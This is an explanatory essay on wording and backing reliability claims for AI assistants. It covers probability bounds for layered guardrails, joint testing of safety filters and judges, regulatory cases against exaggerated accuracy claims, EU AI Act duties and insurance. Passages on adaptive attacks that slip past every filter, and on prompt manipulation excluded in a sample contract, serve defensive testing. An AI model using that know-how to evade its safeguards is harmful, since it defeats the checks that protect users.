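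Suppose retrieval finds the right passages for 98% of messages. The share of replies that are right for the right reason is then at least 0.98 × 0.998, or 97.8%. The airline could get practically the same answer by subtracting both failure rates, 2% and 0.2%, from 100%. This simpler method gives a valid lower bound whether or not the failures are related, and loses little precision when the rates are low. So a vendor rarely needs to assume independence for parts that must all work. It needs that assumption mainly when it claims that backups make failure less likely.

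Leaving out the condition can easily mislead a buyer. "At most 1 error in 500" sounds like a figure for the whole assistant, but with this retrieval step the error rate could be 2.2%, 11 times as high. Contracts can also have circular exclusions. The filter's supplier may exclude subtle attacks because the judge should catch them, and the judge's supplier may exclude all attacks because the filter should have removed them, so a subtle attack can succeed without either supplier breaking its contract.

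### A three-layer proposal for agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building agents around contracts of this kind, each with a probability attached. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it.

- The user layer (U) checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything.
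- The operational layer (O) uses sensors to check that the robot is in conditions it is certified for. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer (F) limits the robot's movements and force while it acts.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, and the robot is safe if all three guarantees hold. Two of the paper's formulas give the probability of this:

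P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

P(O | U) means the probability that the second guarantee holds when the first does. With illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, the first formula gives at least 77%. If the first guarantee stays at 95% and the two conditional probabilities are 94% and 96%, the second formula gives 85.7%. Both formulas are standard probability theory and hold whether or not the guarantees are independent.

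A third formula adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This gives an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound, so a certificate that used it as a minimum could overstate the robot's safety. With 2% for each pair, the formula gives 83.0%, which is higher than the 82.6% they calculate as the exact value. With those inputs, the exact value could be anywhere from 81% to 83%, depending on how often all three layers fail at once. The 82.6% and the 85.7% are also both supposed to be exact for the same robot, so the illustrative inputs can't all be right.

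The paper also proves that three layers are necessary. Checking the safety of a plan, of the surroundings and of a movement becomes possible at a different time for each, so a design with fewer than three stages must either skip a check or do all three inside one component. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the paper counts a component that does all three checks as three hidden layers. The proof gives a good reason to make each check at the right time, but it doesn't show that any particular layer works, and the paper reports no experiments.

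The main assumptions are that each guarantee implies the next layer's assumption and that someone can estimate the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues think estimating them is an open problem, partly because each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent samples. As with conversations, testers can avoid much of this difficulty by sampling whole tasks and recording which guarantees held in each.

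The first layer's guarantee is probably the hardest to check, because the plan must, among other things, do what the user meant, and nobody has an exact specification of that. The other two probabilities apply only to tasks where the plan was acceptable, but in use the operator sees only that the first layer approved it.

### Measuring joint failure directly

A vendor can measure how much its filters' misses overlap by running all the filters on the same unacceptable messages and counting how many get past every one. Many systems stop at the first filter that blocks a message, so during testing the vendor has to keep the others running and record every filter's result.

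Suppose the airline collects 3,000 unacceptable messages, and each of its three filters misses 30 of them. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 0.003 messages will get past all three filters, but 4 do. The measured joint miss rate is 0.13%, and its upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. That bound needs no assumption about how the filters are related. The airline can also use the same records to see what each filter contributes. If removing one filter would let through only one more message, the airline may decide that the filter isn't worth its false rejects.

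The vendor can't support the claim of one in a million by direct measurement, which would take about 3 million unacceptable messages with none getting past all three filters. It could instead assume that the filters fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at such low failure rates. Confirming independence would take about as much testing as measuring how often all three filters fail together.

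The same approach works for long tasks. To support a claim that at most 1 task in 100 fails, the vendor can run 299 whole tasks without a failure. If each task has 1,000 steps, this takes about as many steps as supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 steps, but the vendor needs no assumptions about how the steps affect each other.

The count also depends on how referrals are scored and which model actually ran. One judge in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The higher figure applies to a product with nobody to handle referrals. For another judge, the provider substituted an older model in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call, so a vendor that doesn't log this name may not know which system it has measured.

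Testers who play the attacker should attack the complete system and adjust each attempt according to what got through. If they attack the filters one at a time, they will underestimate the risk, because they never search for messages that get past every filter.

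## Wording the promise and standing behind it

The last step is to turn the evidence into a sentence that customers will read. The vendor should claim no more than the evidence supports and print the conditions beside the claim, because few customers will look for them in a technical report.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | Conditions to print beside it | Words it doesn't support |
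|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule on the only path to an action | "No refund above $50 goes out without a manager's approval." | where the rule gets its facts, who can change it | "safe", "always correct" |
| Identical outputs in repeated runs | "On this deployment, the same text got the same reply in every test." | versions of the model, software and hardware | "accurate", "rule-based" |
| A random test on fresh cases | "At most 1 reply in 1,000 contradicts our refund policy (95% confidence)." | what counted as a failure, which messages, dates, version, refusals, who or what graded | "never", "zero", "secure" |
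| Attacks by hired testers | "Testers attacked the whole system for 200 hours and succeeded three times." | their methods, what they knew about the system | "attack-proof", any rate for future attackers |
| Conformal calibration | "On average, at least 90% of replies contain no false claim." | share of empty replies, date and size of the calibration set | "90% for every customer" |
| A certificate for a filter | "Adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a message we block won't get it through." | which changes it covers, share of bad messages the filter blocks | "robust", "correct" |
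| Formal verification of a network | "For every input in this set, the output meets this condition." | the set, the condition, the verifier, the arithmetic | "provably safe" |
| A solver that relies on a learned translator | "In our test, 98% of the replies the checker approved were right." | share of right replies it approved, share of wrong replies in the test | "mathematically verified" |
| A joint test of several filters | "At most 1 unacceptable message in 300 gets past all three (95% confidence)." | where the messages came from, false rejects | the filters' miss rates multiplied together |
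| A contract to pay | "We will pay you $100 for each reply that contradicts the policy." | exclusions, cap, deadline, proof required | any failure rate |

When a product relies on several of these at once, as many do, the vendor should give each its own sentence, because readers tend to apply the strongest word to the whole product. If an advertisement mentions a mathematical proof of the $50 limit beside a picture of a chat window, many people will assume that the proof also covers the replies.

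The word "guarantee" fits best where a single failure either disproves the claim, as with the fixed rule, or requires the vendor to pay, as with the contract. For a measured rate, "our tests support" is more accurate.

### Four claims rewritten

The claims below are typical of what a vendor might print about the airline's assistant. The test results in the new versions are invented.

"Our assistant never hallucinates" could become:

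> We are 95% confident that at most 1 in 1,000 of version 4.2's replies contradicts the refund policy in force that day. We checked 3,000 random replies to English-speaking customers in November 2026 and found no errors. The assistant passed another 12% of messages to a person. We have not measured how it responds to people who try to trick it.

A vendor that finds this too long for an advertisement could print the first sentence in large type and the rest directly below. But it can't shorten "contradicts the refund policy" to "is wrong", because the staff checked only for contradictions with that policy.

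"Deterministic guardrails make unauthorised refunds impossible" could become:

> The payment software blocks any refund that would bring a booking's total refunds above $50, unless a manager has approved it from their own login. The language model cannot change this limit. It can still wrongly grant a refund within the limit, or promise a larger one that the software then blocks.

"Three layers of AI protection stop 99.9999% of attacks" comes from multiplying three miss rates of 1%. If the vendor has run all three filters on the same messages, it could write:

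> In October 2026 we sent 3,000 abusive or manipulative messages through all three filters, and 4 got past them. We are 95% confident that at most 1 in 300 messages like these would get past. The filters also blocked 2% of acceptable messages. Someone who keeps adapting a message to the filters will succeed more often.

The exact limit here is about 1 in 328. A vendor should round toward the weaker promise, for example to 1 in 300 rather than 1 in 350.

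"Every answer is mathematically verified" could become:

> A solver checks each reply against rules that a language model drew from our refund policy and that our staff reviewed. In a test on 1,000 replies, it approved 410, and 6 of those were wrong. We send customers only approved replies, and a person answers the rest.

This version will probably sell fewer licences, because buyers can see that their staff would have to answer 59% of the messages, but they would find that out in the first week anyway.

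### When a promise expires

Evidence describes a product at one time, and different changes undo different parts of it.

| Change | What lapses | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of a learned component | test rates, conformal thresholds, and certificates and proofs about that component | the $50 check |
| Changed policy text | any rate or proof that used the old policy | certificates, which never covered correctness |
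| New kinds of customer or question | test rates, conformal coverage | proofs and certificates, which hold whoever sends the input |
| A new way of attacking | the results of attack tests | proofs and certificates, within their threat models |
| New server hardware or software | repeatability, and proofs that depend on the arithmetic | the $50 check, if it is still on the only path |

A change in policy is the easiest to overlook because the software stays the same. If the airline decides that managers must approve every refund above $30, the $50 check will still work as designed but enforce the wrong rule. The model can also change without the vendor's knowledge, as happened in Yang's tests when a provider substituted an older version. The promise should therefore name the underlying model as well as the product version.

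European law has a similar idea of expiry for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider must reassess such a system, or have it reassessed, after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples, if the change may affect compliance, and treats a system with a new intended purpose as a new system. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A vendor of any product could likewise write "version 4.2, including daily updates to the flight database", provided it ran its tests while those updates were happening.

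Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, so the vendor also needs a regular check. Suppose it promises at most 1 wrong reply in 1,000 and grades 1,000 random replies each month. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, it will find four or more wrong replies in about 2% of months, so withdrawing the promise after four errors in a month would cause few false alarms. If the error rate rose to 5 in 1,000, the vendor would have about a 73% chance of detecting the rise within a month.

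### A hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000

US authorities have used general consumer protection law against vendors that exaggerate their products' accuracy. The first such settlement by a state attorney general over generative AI involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General said the state's investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals.

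The announcement gives no hallucination rate of its own. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces denied that it had misstated its rate and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement. The company paid no penalty. The case therefore doesn't establish how often the software made severe errors, but we can calculate how much testing the claim would have needed.

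To support a rate of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the company would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations. It had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so the hard part would have been grading them. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, grading 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

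Counting the errors that users correct would not fully avoid this, because users can miss errors. When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its first million summaries, it quoted a hospital's chief medical officer, who cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made. That percentage is encouraging, but a busy doctor may leave a wrong summary unedited because the error is hard to spot, and those errors do the most harm.

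Such an extreme claim is much easier to refute than to support. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would have only a 1% chance of finding a severe hallucination, so finding one would be strong evidence against the claim.

The company's advertised figures were also easy to misread. The 2023 announcement gave the rate as "<.001" in one place and as less than 0.1% in another, both of which mean less than 1 in 1,000. By 2024 the company was advertising a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The product may have improved a hundredfold in a year, but a reader who overlooked the percent sign would not have noticed any change.

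The unit mattered too. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If 0.1% of summaries contained a severe hallucination and errors were independent, about 1.4% of patients would have had at least one. Pieces compared its 0.1% rate with studies that had found serious errors in as many as 10% of patient records, but a record covers much more than one summary. The low rate also depended partly on what Pieces called "human-in-the-loop supervision", so it measured the software and its human supervisors together.

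Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Pieces agreed to disclose what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the figure, and to tell customers about harmful uses and misuses of its products. These duties would force a vendor to fill in most of the blanks from the start of this process. Pieces said in its defence that the industry had no agreed way to classify hallucinations by severity and that it had been developing one. That seems a fair point, but also a good reason to publish the definition, since nobody outside the company could know what "severe" covered.

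### A detector that was 98% accurate

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing.

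The two percentages could both be accurate, because a detector might be right about 98% of academic essays and 53% of blog posts. The problem was that Workado sold its detector for both. The FTC had already warned in 2023 guidance, summarised by Law360, that a performance claim may be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.

Workado could have found the problem in one afternoon by testing its detector on 100 blog posts of known origin. A detector that is right 98% of the time will get ten or more wrong in a random sample of 100 texts less than once in 10,000 tries.

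The FTC later made its order final. Workado may not advertise how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. Workado also had to email customers about the settlement and must report on its compliance for several years. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

The order doesn't specify a sample size or a confidence level. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring concluded in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for such evidence were still developing and would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A vendor that has kept its test messages, grading rules and results is in a good position whichever standard the FTC adopts.

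Customers can also sue, but this is harder. CMS's *LLM let you down?*, a law firm's analysis from the UK, explains that software contracts often exclude nearly all of the vendor's liability, though they can't exclude liability for fraud. A customer would then have to prove that the vendor knowingly made a false statement, or implied one, for example by leaving an obvious misunderstanding uncorrected. Investors in complex financial products have argued in court that statements were implied, not always successfully. The airline would do better to get the sentence it relies on written into the contract.

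### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act will go further and require vendors of high-risk systems to publish accuracy figures. These systems include many used in education, law enforcement and public services, and some safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The airline's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it.

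According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also state the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must include the performance for specific groups of people. That would help because an average guarantee can hide a much lower rate for some customers.

None of this applies yet. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late.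 By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

Even then, vendors have no set number to reach, because the Act names no metric or threshold (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). The paper uses the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. Similarly, if 1% of the airline's messages are unacceptable, a filter that passes everything is 99% accurate.

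In the Act, "accuracy" means how well a system does its job, not just the share of correct answers. Providers must list their metrics in the technical documentation and justify them, but for most of the listed uses they may assess their own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave providers to make the hard choices, such as how many healthy moles a clinic should examine to avoid missing one melanoma. They recommend reporting metrics separately, because a combined score hides how the provider weighed one kind of error against another. The declared figures will make vendors easier to compare, but buyers will still have to decide which errors matter to them.

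### Paying for failures that the vendor expects

A vendor can also stand behind its product with money. It might do this in several ways:

- With a *warranty*, the vendor states in the contract that the product meets a description, and owes a remedy if it doesn't.
- A *service credit* is a discount on the next bill when a measured rate misses its target.
- An *indemnity* covers the buyer's losses from a specified event, often a claim by somebody else. The airline would want one for the case where a passenger sues over a false reply, as Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's misinformation.
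- With *insurance*, another company takes on part of the risk for a premium.

A vendor may offer any of these while knowing that the product will fail. Suppose the airline's assistant sends 600,000 replies a year, 1 in 500 is wrong, and the vendor promises $100 for each wrong reply. The airline notices and proves 300 of the 1,200 wrong replies, so the vendor pays $30,000. If the promise lets the vendor charge 6 cents more per reply, it earns an extra $36,000, which is $6,000 more than it pays out.

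Suppose also that each wrong reply costs the airline $200 in refunds and staff time. The airline then loses $240,000 a year and gets back $30,000, which is less than the $36,000 it paid for the promise. The promise also gives the vendor little reason to improve the product. If halving the error rate would cost the vendor $50,000, it would save the airline $120,000 but the vendor only $15,000 in payments, so the vendor would do better to leave the errors alone.

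The promise does contain some information about safety. Offering it is profitable only if

extra income per reply > failure rate × share of failures the buyer proves × payment per failure.

With the numbers above, the failure rate has to be below 0.06 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or about 1 in 400. If the vendor paid $1,000 per failure and the airline could prove every one, it would have to be below about 1 in 17,000. The larger the payment and the easier it is to claim, the better evidence it is that the vendor believes failures are rare, though the vendor may be wrong. Buyers also rarely know how much of the price pays for the promise. The same considerations apply to Glia's guarantee to its banks and to the one that Pieces offered in 2023, when it said that it contractually guaranteed its low hallucination rate.

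Insurers have a stronger reason to examine a product before they cover it, because they lose money if it fails and they didn't build it. *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) describes two products from Armilla, a start-up that works with Lloyd's of London. One is a performance guarantee that AI vendors can give their customers, backed by a group of reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). The other is liability cover for businesses that use AI. Among other insurers, Relm sells policies for AI companies, and AXA XL has added cover for generative AI to its cyber insurance.

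A broker told Weldon that Armilla's warranty pays if a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters" and causes a financial loss. Under ordinary professional liability cover, the customer would typically have to sue the vendor first. Faster payment is an advantage, but whether the warranty pays at all depends on how the contract defines the parameters. If the contract sets a limit of 1 wrong reply in 500, a single wrong reply is within the parameters, and the warranty doesn't pay however expensive the mistake is.

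Shared failures are a problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 200 vendors, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $2 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than six claims in a year is below 1%. But if all 200 products use the same language model and fail together when it has a bad update, the insurer pays $200 million in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The average is the same, but a small insurer might go bankrupt in the bad year. So a buyer should also ask whether the insurer could pay all its claims at once.

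### Which terms to read

The definition of the event decides most disputes. "Hallucination" is too vague, so the contract should refer to something both sides can look up, such as the policy text in force on the day of the reply.

*Exclusions* can remove most of what the definition covers. An exclusion for "adversarial inputs" is reasonable if the contract defines them, but otherwise the vendor could apply it to any strangely worded message. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* warn that the companies behind the most advanced models often disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs, and that suppliers may pass these exclusions on to their customers. They advise asking to see the supplier's terms with the model company.

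A *cap* limits the total payment. In the example above, a cap of $20,000 a year would make the guarantee profitable even if every reply were wrong, at least until the airline cancelled. The airline could then learn nothing about the failure rate from the promise. The lawyers at Pinsent Masons note that an AI failure may affect many cases at once, which can justify a higher cap. Contracts sometimes set a separate "super-cap" for specified events, such as using the customer's data to train a model without permission.

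The *burden of proof* determines how many failures the vendor pays for. If the airline has to prove each one, it needs complete logs and the right to use them, and it will still miss errors that no customer reports. The contract could instead require both sides to grade a random sample of replies every quarter and base the payment on the result. This catches unreported errors, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two wrong replies in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

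For the first quarter of 2027, when the airline expects to send 150,000 replies, the clause might read:

> The vendor will pay $100 for each reply from version 4.2 that contradicts the refund policy in force that day, up to $40,000 for the quarter. The airline must submit the logged reply within 60 days. If the two sides disagree, an independent reviewer named in this contract will decide from the log. The vendor need not pay if it proves that the customer's message contained instructions meant to manipulate the model.

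If 1 reply in 500 were wrong and the airline found every error, the vendor would owe $30,000. The error rate would have to rise by a third before the cap applied.
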